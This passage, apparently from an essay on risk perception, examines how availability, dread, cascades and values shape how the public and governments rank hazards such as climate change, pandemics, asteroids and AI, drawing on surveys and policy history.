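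A simple availability account predicts the opposite. After two hours of images of a frozen New York, viewers should have found extreme climate change easier to picture and so judged it more likely. Perhaps they found an ice age that arrives within days so absurd that they became more skeptical of extreme events in general. Their concern rose anyway, so the film seems to have changed how they felt about climate change without convincing them that it was probable.

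The State of SIE, a guide to entertainment with a social purpose, suggests that the film's images mattered more than any sense of immediate threat. That may be true of how viewers felt. Leiserowitz had found that Americans mostly associated global warming with distant things like melting ice, and the film set the disaster in Manhattan.

### Why climate change might fail to frighten people

The psychologist Elke Weber gave a well-known account of why people worry too little about climate change in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). She argued that worry drives people to protect themselves, and that they worry much more about what they have experienced than about statistics they have read. Climate change is a shift in averages and odds over decades, which people can't see directly.

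Experience is a poor guide to whether a risk has changed, because each person sees so few cases. Suppose a severe drought has a 2% chance of happening each year, and climate change doubles this to 4%. A farmer's chance of getting through ten years without one falls only from 82% to 66%. Two in three farmers will see no drought in the decade after the risk doubles, and may conclude that nothing has changed. The third will have a drought fresh in memory and may overestimate how often they occur.

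Weber also suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry", so becoming more afraid of one thing makes them less afraid of others. She described a "single action bias" too, in which people take one step against a danger, feel better and stop. She gave the example of American farmers who, after adapting to climate change in one way, such as by changing how they farmed, were less likely to do anything else. If she was right, frightening people about climate change could be a poor way of getting them to do much about it.

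Her subtitle says that global warming does not scare us "(yet)", and concern has grown since she wrote. The share of Americans calling climate change a major threat rose from 40% in 2013 to 60% in 2020, and the share of Britons naming it as a likely cause of extinction rose 11 points between 2016 and January 2022. No single event like the invasion of Ukraine explains either increase, so a slow hazard can evidently rise in the ranking without a sudden shock. Fires, floods and years of campaigning may have had a gradual effect.

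Political differences over climate change are hard to explain by experience of the weather, because people on both sides have lived through much the same summers. In 2020, 88% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans called climate change a major threat. In Britain in January 2022, 61% of Labour voters named it as a likely cause of extinction, compared with 30% of Conservatives, while the two groups were only three points apart on nuclear war. Weber's theory may explain why climate change frightens people less than it otherwise would, but it doesn't explain why some people are more frightened than others.

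### Is there a limited budget of worry?

COVID-19 offered a chance to test the idea of a finite pool of worry. In mid-April 2020, a team led by Ann Bostrom of the University of Washington surveyed 3,203 American internet users for *Credible Threat* (Bostrom, Böhm et al., 2020). They randomly assigned people to answer questions about either the coronavirus or climate change. The questions resembled those of the psychometric paradigm, such as how much the danger filled people with dread and how well scientists understood it.

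The coronavirus and climate change received similar ratings. People considered both serious threats that were hard to control and unfairly distributed. Even with much of the country under lockdown, they rated the coronavirus only slightly more dreadful than climate change. They thought scientists understood the virus less well, but that they personally could do more to slow or stop it.

At the end, 800 participants saw a list of six kinds of research, three on pandemics and three on climate change, and chose any they wanted the government to fund. The table shows the average number they chose.

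| Earlier questions were about | Pandemic research (of 3) | Climate research (of 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coronavirus | 1.72 | 0.61 |
| Climate change | 1.45 | 1.00 |

People who had just answered a few survey questions about the coronavirus supported less climate research than the others did. Of the coronavirus group, 64% chose none, compared with 41% of those who had answered questions about climate change. Bostrom and colleagues see this as support for the idea that people have a limited budget of worry, so concern about one danger leaves less for others.

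The same data also include evidence against a limit on worry. People who supported more pandemic research tended to support more climate research too, with a correlation of 0.41 after adjusting for political orientation. If each person had a fixed amount of worry, more worry about one problem would leave less for the other. Some people may simply favor government research more than others do, while each person still favors whatever they have just been thinking about. That would produce both results without any limit on worry. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that testing the idea properly would require following people over time.

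Polls over time have mostly gone against the idea that people have a fixed budget of concern. In Pew's March 2020 survey, concern about disease reached 79%, while concern about climate change, at 60%, was higher than the year before among both Democrats and Republicans. In Britain, nuclear war gained 18 points after the invasion of Ukraine, while climate change lost one. YouGov let people choose up to three answers, which might have forced them to drop one cause to add another, but in January 2022 they chose only about two on average, so most had room to add nuclear war. People may have limited attention on a given day without having a fixed amount of concern to divide among catastrophes.

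### What each hazard deserves

Comparing the public's ranking with a formal assessment of the risks makes it easier to tell whether events have distorted the public's view. In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* published an assessment of 17 threats to health over the next 75 years. According to UA.News' *ШІ та ядерна війна можуть призвести до вимирання людства до 2100 року*, the commission thought that two of them could cause human extinction, though with a low probability: nuclear war, mainly through famine after smoke blocked the sunlight, and malicious use of AI, for example to make a biological weapon. It considered the other 15, including climate change and natural pandemics, major threats but not likely routes to extinction.

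By that standard, the British public has good reason to rank nuclear war first among extinction risks, and COVID-19 gave it little reason to rank natural pandemics higher. AI, which 17% of Britons named in 2023, would rank much higher. Climate change would rank lower, though many people who name it are probably thinking of how much harm it will do. The commission's figures support their concern about harm. Limiting warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C would save an estimated 1.89 billion years of healthy life, or about 25 million per year over the 75 years.

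## Do governments rank risks by the same images?

Public worry about a large hazard helps prevent a catastrophe only when someone, usually a government, acts on it. A frightening image can affect policy because voters demand action, or because officials watch the same news and react as voters do. Officials may also act on a fear they don't share, because disagreeing in public would be too politically damaging.

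Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, argue that governments neglect the probability of frightening hazards much as individuals do. Their explanation combines the first two routes, since lawmakers are human and also respond to pressure from a frightened public.

The crash of TWA Flight 800 off New York in 1996, which killed all 230 people on board, may be an example of the third. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) reports indications that the officials responsible did not think terrorists had caused the crash. But rumors of a bomb or a missile were spreading, and a flat denial would have seemed callous, so the officials publicly treated the rumors as serious. A White House commission proposed extensive new security measures 45 days after it was set up. Their estimated direct cost to taxpayers was $400 million a year.

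### How an alarm spreads

Kuran, an economist, and Sunstein, the legal scholar who named probability neglect, call this kind of process an availability cascade. Public talk of a danger makes it seem more likely, which produces more talk. This happens because people who know little about the danger take other people's opinions as evidence, and people who have doubts keep quiet to protect their reputations.

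The first motive can mislead even people who reason well. Suppose a waste dump is safe, but the residents think it equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. There is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two to speak both have misleading clues and call the dump dangerous. If they do, and the third resident's clue suggests that it is safe, one of the earlier opinions cancels out her clue and the other still points to danger. She puts the chance of danger at 70% and calls the dump dangerous too. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a thousand people can all call a safe dump dangerous because the first two had misleading clues.

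The second motive makes this worse, because people who doubt the danger stop saying so and nobody hears their evidence. The talk also makes the danger easier to recall, so it seems even more likely to anyone who judges by availability.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, an abandoned waterway near Niagara Falls where a chemical company buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. The local government later built a neighborhood and a school there. The canal overflowed in 1976 after several wet years, and newspapers began to report burned children and black sludge. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, went door to door organizing protests and took coffins to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. In 1978, the state's health commissioner called the site a public health time bomb, and the governor, who was running for re-election, agreed to move 239 families.

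In 1980, someone leaked a study that other scientists had not yet reviewed. It reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. A panel of experts appointed by the governor accepted none of the reports of serious harm to health, but this had little effect. President Carter ordered another 700 families relocated, and Congress created the Superfund program to clean up toxic waste sites, giving it $13.6 billion by 1994. Kuran and Sunstein argue that nobody had ever proved that Love Canal was a significant risk, and that the money could have saved many more lives if the government had spent it on problems like smoking and poor diet.

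The Love Canal case is less clear than Kuran and Sunstein suggest. They drew heavily on a book by Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist who doubted many environmental health scares, and they wrote before some follow-up research was complete. In 2011, researchers at New York's health department reported that babies born at Love Canal before the evacuation were about 40% more likely to be premature than babies elsewhere in upstate New York, although the numbers were small. Residents with chemicals in their basements also had some reason to leave before any study was complete.

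Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that readers may dispute their examples, and that cascades can do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. They count the American civil rights movement and campaigns against smoking among the beneficial cascades. Concern about a danger may therefore still be justified even if it spread through a cascade.

### The EPA checks its own priorities

*Unfinished Business* (1987), a report by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), compared the agency's work with its experts' view of the risks. About 75 EPA managers and specialists judged 31 environmental problems by the harm they did to health, nature and property. The report examined whether the agency was spending too much on low-level toxic exposures at the expense of other risks, including climate change.

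As Hammitt recounts in *Comparative Risk Analysis*, the agency's budget and staffing matched public perceptions of risk more closely than they matched the staff's own ranking. Polls showed the public was very concerned about chemical waste but not about indoor air pollution or global warming. The experts considered hazardous waste sites a relatively low risk that received a lot of money, and indoor air pollution a greater risk that received little. The agency's outside scientific advisers broadly supported the staff's work in their review, *Reducing Risk* (1990).

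The EPA couldn't freely move money from one problem to another, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that spending follows public fear. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out that the EPA took its powers from a dozen or so separate laws with different aims and standards. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, likewise blames these legal requirements, along with public pressure, bureaucratic habits and poor data. The legal and public-fear explanations partly overlap, though, since Congress passed the Superfund law soon after Love Canal, and the law continued to direct money to waste sites long after the television crews had left.

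The EPA's report acknowledged another weakness in the comparison. A problem may be low-risk *because* an agency spends money on it. If a city stopped treating its drinking water because few people were getting sick from it, many more would soon get sick. A ranking of the remaining risks doesn't show where the next dollar would do the most good.

The experts also left out qualities that matter to the public, such as whether a risk is voluntary, so the two rankings could have differed even if both groups had agreed about the harm.

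### One hundred risks, two at a time

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether people's priorities come from mistaken beliefs about harm or from their values. For *Priorities for Preventive Action* (2018), he surveyed 3,000 Americans in June and July 2017 about 100 threats to life. These included every cause that killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015, as well as possible catastrophes such as nuclear war, asteroids and AI.

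Participants compared two risks at a time. Some chose which one the federal government should spend more to reduce. Others chose which had harmed or killed more Americans in the past year, which was more unfair to its victims, which the government had more responsibility to reduce, which could do more harm in a disastrous year, which was more likely to get worse, or which worried them more. A risk's score on each question was the percentage of its comparisons in which participants chose it. Cancer, for example, scored 88% on spending. The method prevents people from calling everything a top priority, but it can't show whether they overestimate all the risks at once.

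Participants correctly judged which risks killed more Americans in 72% of comparisons, and the correlation between perceived and actual deaths across the 100 risks was 0.82. But their beliefs about deaths had little to do with how they wanted the government to spend money. They ranked terrorism third for spending but 51st for deaths, close to bicycle accidents. They also considered it the second most unfair risk, after child abuse, and the government's second greatest responsibility, after nuclear war.

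Friedman then estimated how much each score contributed to priority with the others held constant. A 10-point higher score on unfairness went with a priority score about 4.1 points higher. The figure was 3.4 points for government responsibility and only 1.1 for harm, which was too small to distinguish confidently from zero. Harm alone explained about a third of the variation in priority, and adding unfairness and responsibility raised that to 83%.

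People may also favor spending on a small risk because they think spending keeps it small, as the EPA suggested about its own work. Friedman checked this by asking other participants where the government should spend an *extra* $1 billion. Their ranking was almost the same, with a correlation of 0.95.

The table shows the ranks of terrorism and some possible catastrophes, where 1 is the highest of the 100 risks.

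| Risk | Spending priority | Harm last year | Unfairness | Government responsibility | Disaster potential | Worry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorism | 3 | 58 | 2 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Biological terrorism | 14 | 86 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Nuclear war | 21 | 96 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Pandemics | 37 | 88 | 15 | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| Climate change | 38 | 79 | 78 | 28 | 61 | 46 |
| AI | 88 | 95 | 93 | 69 | 97 | 90 |
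| Asteroid collision | 97 | 100 | 94 | 83 | 85 | 95 |

Nuclear war and AI make a useful comparison, because participants thought that neither had done much harm in the past year. In Friedman's supplementary tables, the formula based only on harm gives them almost the same predicted priority score, 0.32 for nuclear war and 0.33 for AI. The version with all three factors is

priority = −0.066 + 0.287 × harm + 0.479 × unfairness + 0.370 × responsibility

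Nuclear war scored 0.15 on perceived harm, 0.70 on unfairness and 0.86 on responsibility, for which the formula gives a priority score of 0.63. AI scored 0.17, 0.26 and 0.39, which gives 0.25. The actual priority scores were 0.66 and 0.26, so the formula accounts for nearly the whole gap even though the two risks scored almost the same on harm.

Participants may still have misjudged future harm. Friedman asked about harm in the past year, when nuclear war had killed nobody, so the harm score doesn't measure how likely people thought a nuclear war was. The question about a disastrous year comes closer to measuring expectations, and participants ranked AI 97th on it, below choking. Perhaps they had good reasons in 2017 to expect little harm from AI, or perhaps they couldn't think of any way it could kill people. If they couldn't imagine AI having victims, they would also have had trouble seeing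 it as unfair to them.

Disaster potential and worry had no clear effect on priority in Friedman's main analysis. When he analyzed the individual comparisons instead of the averages for each risk, both predicted priority, though less strongly than unfairness and responsibility did.

Unfairness also overlaps with dread. Participants tended to call a risk unfair when victims couldn't control their exposure to it, when someone inflicted it deliberately, or when it caused extreme suffering. Slovic's group would have counted lack of control toward dread. So Friedman's results are strong evidence against the idea that people want money spent on fighting terrorism because they think it kills many Americans, but much weaker evidence that dread doesn't matter.

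Judgments of probability mattered more in an earlier survey. In *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 nonexperts answered similar questions about various risks. How much people wanted done about a risk depended largely on how much it worried them, and their worry depended a good deal on how likely they thought the harm was. The experts thought harm was less likely than the nonexperts did. The two surveys may disagree partly because the chance of future harm is not the same as the number of deaths last year.

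Government spending doesn't follow voters' priorities very closely either. In Friedman's survey, terrorism ranked high and the government spent a lot on it, as one would expect if voters were getting their way. But warfare, despite the size of the defense budget, ranked only 24th, below diabetes, prescription drug abuse and air pollution, which ranked sixth.

### Catastrophes that nobody remembers

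Most of the cases in Kuran and Sunstein's article are dangers that alarmed the public more than the experts. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, argues that the rarest catastrophes alarm the public less than the experts. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016), his article, is named after the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Societies can learn to manage a fishery by seeing stocks fall, but Wiener thinks they mismanage rare global catastrophes because they never get such experience.

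He gives three reasons for the neglect. People have no examples to recall, so the danger seems remote. They become numb to very large numbers of victims, and feel less about a billion deaths than about one child in a well. And the threat of punishment or lawsuits deters people less when the disaster might also destroy the courts.

Wiener concludes that the best argument for acting early against such risks is that societies can't learn from them by trial and error, rather than that the risks are uncertain. A government can ban a food additive that turns out to be harmful and do better with the next one, but it can't learn from an extinction. But he warns that precautions against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another, so a government still has to compare them carefully.

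His theory predicts that a government will take a catastrophe more seriously after experiencing something like it, and that experts will worry about the rarest ones before the public does. Infectious disease and asteroids provide rough tests.

### Disease before and after COVID-19

The World Economic Forum surveys several hundred or more experts and leaders each year for its *Global Risks Report*. Many of them advise or work for governments, though the ranking isn't a government's own. In the 2015 edition, based on a survey taken during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, they ranked the spread of infectious disease second among global risks by impact. By the 2020 edition, based on answers from the autumn of 2019, it had fallen to tenth by impact and was outside the top ten by likelihood. In the 2021 edition, it was first by impact and fourth by likelihood.

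The Forum then began asking how severe each risk would be over different periods. Infectious disease came sixth on the ten-year list in 2022 and dropped out of the top ten in 2023. This rise and fall looks a lot like the effect of availability, and it seems stronger than the change in how the British public ranked causes of extinction after COVID-19. A pandemic in progress is a good reason to rank disease first over the next two years, but a much weaker reason to change a judgment about the next decade.

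For years before COVID-19, the British government ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest threats in its National Risk Register, the public list of emergencies that the country should prepare for. In the 2017 edition, it warned of up to 750,000 deaths. This is evidence that officials can recognize dangers they have not lived through, although they had the 1918 flu as an example.

The same edition treated other new infectious diseases as a much smaller problem and suggested that an outbreak might kill up to 100 people in Britain, where COVID-19 later killed more than 200,000. The estimate was sensible if the next new disease behaved like SARS, which had killed nobody in the country in 2003. But like Kates's flood-plain managers, the officials had let past cases limit how bad they thought a new one could be. In 2024, the public inquiry into Britain's handling of COVID-19 concluded that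 the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

Spending to prepare for the next pandemic did not soar after 2020, which suggests that experience alone does not overcome neglect. In 2021, the Biden administration proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years on pandemic preparation, a small fraction of the trillions that COVID-19 had cost the United States. Congress never funded the plan at close to that scale. The World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed about $10.5 billion more a year from abroad to prepare. The Pandemic Fund, which governments created in 2022 to help fill that gap, raised about $2 billion in total in its first year or so.

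Wiener's theory explains why governments neglect a disaster that has no precedent, but not why they would neglect one that had just happened. Politics probably explains some of the neglect after COVID-19, since Democrats and Republicans drew such different conclusions from it. Even when voters remember the last pandemic, they can't see one that was prevented, so nobody gets credit for preventing it.

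### Why there is an asteroid program

No asteroid has killed large numbers of people in recorded history. In Friedman's survey, asteroid collisions ranked last for harm and 97th for priority, ahead of only hernias, volcanic eruptions and extraterrestrials. Yet NASA has an office for planetary defense, and in 2022 it deliberately crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit.

Experts began this effort, as Wiener would predict. In 1980, the physicist Luis Alvarez and his colleagues proposed that an impact had wiped out the dinosaurs. After an asteroid passed fairly close to Earth in 1989, Congress asked NASA to study the danger, and in 1992 a team of astronomers proposed a search for large asteroids.

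In July 1994, fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. Telescopes recorded dark scars in its atmosphere, some wider than the Earth. It was the first time people could watch a large collision as it happened. During the same week, a committee of the House of Representatives voted to have NASA plan a search for every large comet and asteroid that might hit the Earth. In 1998, NASA committed itself to finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometer across within ten years, a goal it reached only slightly late.

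The comet probably made it easier to take the danger seriously. Astronomers had complained of a "giggle factor", meaning that politicians found the subject funny, and photographs of a damaged planet were harder to dismiss. But the proposal for a search was already two years old when the comet hit, and NASA took another four years to set its goal. By then there had also been a false alarm about a possible collision in 2028, and Hollywood was about to release two films about impacts. The comet seems to have helped a plan scientists had already made, but it's hard to say how much longer it would have taken otherwise.

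NASA's spending on near-Earth objects rose later, from $4 million in 2009 to $20 million in 2012 and $40 million in 2014. In February 2013, a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. The explosion may explain some of the second increase, but not the first, which happened before it.

Asteroids were an easy case because the search was cheap, it required no industry to change, and astronomers could measure their progress by counting what they had found. The public didn't oppose it either. In a 2018 Pew Research Center poll, 62% of Americans called monitoring asteroids a top priority for NASA, far more than said the same about sending people to Mars. People can hold that view and still rank asteroids near the bottom of 100 threats to life. The program is good evidence that governments can prepare for a catastrophe without having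 suffered one, at least when preparing costs very little.

### AI on the official lists

AI's position on the World Economic Forum's lists depends almost entirely on how far ahead respondents are looking. The table shows how they ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" by severity among 33 or 34 global risks.

| Edition | Next two years | Next ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 29th | 6th |
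| 2025 | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | 30th | 5th |

People can cite the first column to argue that experts neglect AI, or the second to argue that they are obsessed with it. A straightforward explanation for the gap is that respondents expect AI to become more capable. They may also find it easier to imagine serious harm from AI in a vaguer, more distant future. The rankings can't separate these explanations. They also aren't rankings of extinction risk, because the Forum's category covers any harm that AI does to people, businesses, economies or nature.

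Some of the harm from AI is listed under other risks. Respondents ranked misinformation and disinformation first on the two-year list in both 2024 and 2025, and the Forum's reports linked that concern partly to AI tools that can produce convincing fake text and video. Respondents therefore ranked a familiar harm that AI makes worse far above AI itself, which came close to the bottom.

In Britain, AI's position depends partly on how officials organize the list of risks. The National Risk Register scores each emergency by its likelihood and the impact of a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a specific account of how it might unfold. The 2023 edition gave a pandemic a 5% to 25% chance within five years and the highest impact score. It listed AI separately as a "chronic" risk, a long-term problem like climate change or antibiotic resistance, and gave it no score. The 2025 edition covered only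 acute emergencies, and the government published a separate analysis of chronic risks, including AI, later that year.

This method favors concrete hazards, regardless of how officials feel about them. A hazard that could cause harm in many uncertain ways is hard to reduce to one scenario, and without a scenario it isn't scored or ranked. AI has no score, so a minister can't use the register to compare it with a pandemic or a power failure, though this doesn't mean that British officials consider AI unimportant.

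In December 2022, the United States passed a law requiring a broader comparison, an assessment of global catastrophic risks that included those from emerging technologies. Senators had introduced the bill that summer, before ChatGPT's release made AI a common topic of conversation, so here too officials acted before the public was paying much attention.

The RAND Corporation published the assessment in 2024. It covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. RAND's researchers described how each could cause a catastrophe and whether the risk was changing, and judged that it was rising for the four that depend most on human activity, including AI. They did not focus on probabilities. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth from craters and counts of the objects in nearby orbits, but nobody has a comparable record for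 AI, so ranking the six by probability would have meant comparing measured rates with guesses.

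## Is AI ranked low because it is abstract?

When pollsters ask what might cause human extinction, people usually rank AI well below nuclear war and climate change. People who think this ranking is wrong often blame availability. They argue that nobody can remember an AI catastrophe and few people can picture one, so the danger doesn't feel real.

### The neglect argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the best-known book on AI extinction, argued in a 2008 chapter that cognitive biases can distort how people judge global risks in general. Like Tversky and Kahneman, he cited research on flood plains, including the finding that people take fewer precautions once a dam stops the small floods. He also thought that people reason differently about extinction than about ordinary deaths, so someone who would never hurt a child may wonder aloud whether humanity deserves to survive.

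In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave availability as one of several reasons why existential risks are neglected, along with the short horizons of politicians. He argued that judging dangers by past examples usually works fairly well but can't work for extinction, because no one would survive to learn from it. Ord estimated the chance that various hazards would destroy humanity's future within a hundred years, either by extinction or by a collapse with no recovery. He gave 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

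Both writers wanted to explain why people neglect extinction in general. Their explanations don't show why people rank AI below nuclear war, since neither has ever caused an extinction. Explaining that ranking requires the further premise that people find an AI catastrophe harder to picture than a nuclear one and rate it lower for that reason.

Research on dread could support the opposite prediction. *AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz, 2026) quotes the risk analyst James Hammitt as saying that people tolerate risks they are used to and fear new ones. He thinks AI "generates huge social concern" because people neither understand it nor feel in control of it. On his account, the unfamiliarity that makes AI hard to picture should also make people rank it higher.

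### How the question changes the ranking

In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 American adults to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. According to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% an asteroid and 16% AI. AI was slightly ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis (15%) and a religious apocalypse (12%).

Other surveys have used different formats. The research organization Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 Americans in April 2023 to pick the single most likely cause, and AI came last of the five specific hazards listed. That same month, YouGov asked Americans to rate the likelihood of each cause separately. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults what was most likely to end humanity in the next 100 years and gave them three blank spaces for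 their answers.

A survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, published in 2019, asked Americans how likely each of 15 global risks was to happen within ten years. AI and synthetic biology tied for last in the full results, which are in GovAI's *Appendix C*.

| Survey | Form of answer | Nuclear war | AI | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rethink Priorities, US, April 2023 | One cause | 42% | 4% | 10.5 |
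| Elsey and Moss, Britain, 2024 | Three causes in people's own words | 42% | 9% | 4.7 |
| YouGov, US, August 2025 | Up to three causes from a list | 55% | 16% | 3.4 |
| YouGov, US, April 2023 | Share calling each cause at least somewhat likely | 70% | 44% | 1.6 |
| GovAI, US, published 2019 | Average likelihood of each risk | 49% (weapons of mass destruction) | 45% | 1.1 |

The two American polls from April 2023 make the fairest comparison. Nuclear war led AI by more than ten to one when people had to pick a single cause, but by only 1.6 to one when they rated each cause. A single choice shows only what each person ranks first, so if ten people all think nuclear war has a 6% chance of ending humanity and AI a 5% chance, nuclear war gets all ten votes.

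The neglect argument is about how likely people think an AI catastrophe is, so likelihood ratings test it most directly, and they show the smallest gaps between AI and other risks. But Zhang and Dafoe found a near tie partly because they asked about "harmful consequences of AI", which could include lost jobs or a crashed car as well as catastrophe.

Other risks can also crowd out AI when people can choose only a few from a list. In YouGov's 2025 poll, only 12% of Republicans chose climate change, compared with 56% of Democrats, while slightly more Republicans than Democrats chose AI (18% against 12%). Elsey and Moss found that British supporters of the right-wing party Reform UK tended to mention AI most, and suggested that they might have had a space left because so few of them mentioned climate change. This explanation fits the American poll less well. People who gave an answer chose about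 2.3 causes on average, so many could have added AI without dropping another cause.

Writing down an answer from memory is closest to what the availability heuristic describes. In 2023, 17% of Britons chose AI from YouGov's list, but only 9% of respondents wrote it down in Elsey and Moss's survey, even though nearly all of them named three causes and YouGov's respondents typically chose about two. As a share of all answers, which adjusts for this difference, AI made up roughly 8% of the causes people chose from the list and 3% of those they wrote down, whereas climate change made up about 19% in both surveys. Many people apparently accept AI as a danger when they see it on a list but don't think of it on their own.

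This is the best survey evidence that AI comes to mind less readily than other hazards. But people can fail to mention something they could easily picture if asked. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people may also think of AI but leave it out for fear of looking silly.

In 2023, Rethink Priorities looked for that kind of embarrassment by asking Americans what share of *other* people thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while an estimated 9% said they thought so themselves. People may have been hiding their own views a little, or overestimating how worried others were.

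### Giving the danger a more specific name

If AI ranks low because it is abstract, naming a specific harm should raise it. Zhang and Dafoe's survey allows a rough test with other hazards, because its list included two overlapping risks, "failure to address climate change" and the more specific "extreme weather events". People gave failure to address climate change the lowest average impact of all 15 risks, 2.25 on a scale that GovAI's *Appendix B* gives as 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic). They gave extreme weather events 2.73 and also thought them more likely.

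Synthetic biology similarly scored lower than the spread of infectious diseases (2.33 against 2.69), although an engineered disease is one of the main reasons to fear it. AI scored 2.29. These pairs aren't exact equivalents, since extreme weather also happens without climate change, but the differences are in the direction the neglect argument predicts.

AI ranked much higher in spring 2026, when Chapman University asked about specific harms from AI in its annual survey of Americans' fears. Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* reports that 51.9% of more than 1,200 respondents feared AI harming the political process, about the same share as feared another world war. Nearly half (49.7%) feared it hurting the economy. Both fears ranked above climate change, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Chapman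 had not asked about AI before, so the result doesn't show that fear of AI has grown.

These fears aren't ranked by how easy they are to picture, though. Losing a job to a machine is much more definite than harm to "the political process", yet the fear of AI replacing workers ranked well below the fear of that harm, somewhere in the top 25. Naming a specific harm may raise AI's ranking mainly by connecting AI to something people already worry about. Corrupt government officials topped Chapman's list, as in previous years.

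A message test has a similar problem. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), an advocacy group's paper, reports that existential risk was the weakest of several themes among 1,063 people, while jobs and children were the strongest. The paper recommends campaigning on everyday harms to build support for rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. That may be good tactics, but the test doesn't show how much concreteness matters, because people may respond to job losses because they seem more likely or closer than extinction.

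The bottom of YouGov's list is hard to explain only by how easily people can picture each danger. Films have made zombies and alien invasions easy to picture, but only 3% and 2% of people chose them. Asteroids, which have also appeared in films and have no great death toll on record, got 22%. Presumably people consider whether something could happen at all before they consider how likely it is. Being easy to picture would then raise the ranking only of dangers that people already think possible.

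### Believing in the danger without putting it first

Many people who think AI could end humanity don't treat it as a leading political issue. In a poll of 3,008 registered US voters from late May and early June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

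A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two issues. About 2% of voters did both, or roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely. Among the 73% who did not think extinction likely, about 5% put AI in their top two, or about 4% of all voters. These figures are very approximate because of rounding, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to make little difference to whether a voter calls it a top issue.

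Jain's explanation is close to the neglect argument. He and a colleague argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. In the poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries except software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. This fits his view, though voters may just have judged correctly where jobs were most at risk. The "don't care" in the title goes too far, because someone who can name only two issues may care a good deal about AI and still choose prices and health care.

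*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to devote far more resources to preventing extinction, but they saw it as one of several important issues, and reasoned arguments did little to change this. Americans said the chance of extinction would have to be around 30% before they would call preventing it society's very highest priority, and they put the actual chance this century at 5% (both figures are medians).

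By those standards, a typical American who leaves extinction off a list of two top issues is being consistent, so we don't need to blame a failure of imagination. Voters who call extinction likely are harder to explain, if they mean a chance above 30%. That threshold is also very high, since in a world of 8 billion people, a 30% chance of everyone dying means 2.4 billion expected deaths, not counting people not yet born.

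People's views of how bad extinction would be may partly explain AI's low ranking. In Schubert and colleagues' first study, 78% of 183 Americans called human extinction bad. On average, they rated funding to prevent it as somewhat more important than funding for other areas of government, such as education and health care (5.4 on a scale where 4 meant equally important). These results may look inconsistent with Jain's poll because a survey about extinction makes people think about it, whereas in a question about political issues it competes with every other issue.

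Schubert and colleagues then asked British participants about Parfit's three outcomes. Of those who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst, only 23% agreed with him that the step from 80% dying to extinction was the greater loss. The researchers changed the scenario for other groups to find out why:

| Version of the scenario | Share who thought the step to extinction was the greater loss |
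| --- | --- |
| Original | 23% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% |
| People become unable to have children instead of dying | 47% |
| A reminder that survivors could have a long future | 50% |
| Survivors go on to a long and extremely good future | 77% |

Americans showed a similar pattern with lower percentages, although the result for infertility was too weak to be sure of. The researchers concluded that people focus on the victims' suffering and overlook what would have come afterwards. So the abstract thing people seem to neglect is future generations, not AI. A one-paragraph reminder doubled the share of British participants who took future generations into account.

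Someone who sees little extra harm in extinction has little reason to rank AI above nuclear war just because AI might leave no survivors. Schubert and colleagues also found that people who work on reducing existential risks consistently agreed with Parfit. So some of their disagreement with the public is about values, and more vivid images of an AI catastrophe wouldn't remove it.

### Other reasons for ranking AI low

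People may think that AI is less likely than other risks to cause a catastrophe. This is an alternative to the neglect argument only if they have some other reason for thinking so, such as the lack of any AI disaster so far. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that if he had to worry about either an AI or a virus escaping and killing millions, it was "no contest. The worry is the virus." Etzioni has worked on AI for decades and can presumably imagine it going wrong, so he is unlikely to rank it lower because he lacks images of it.

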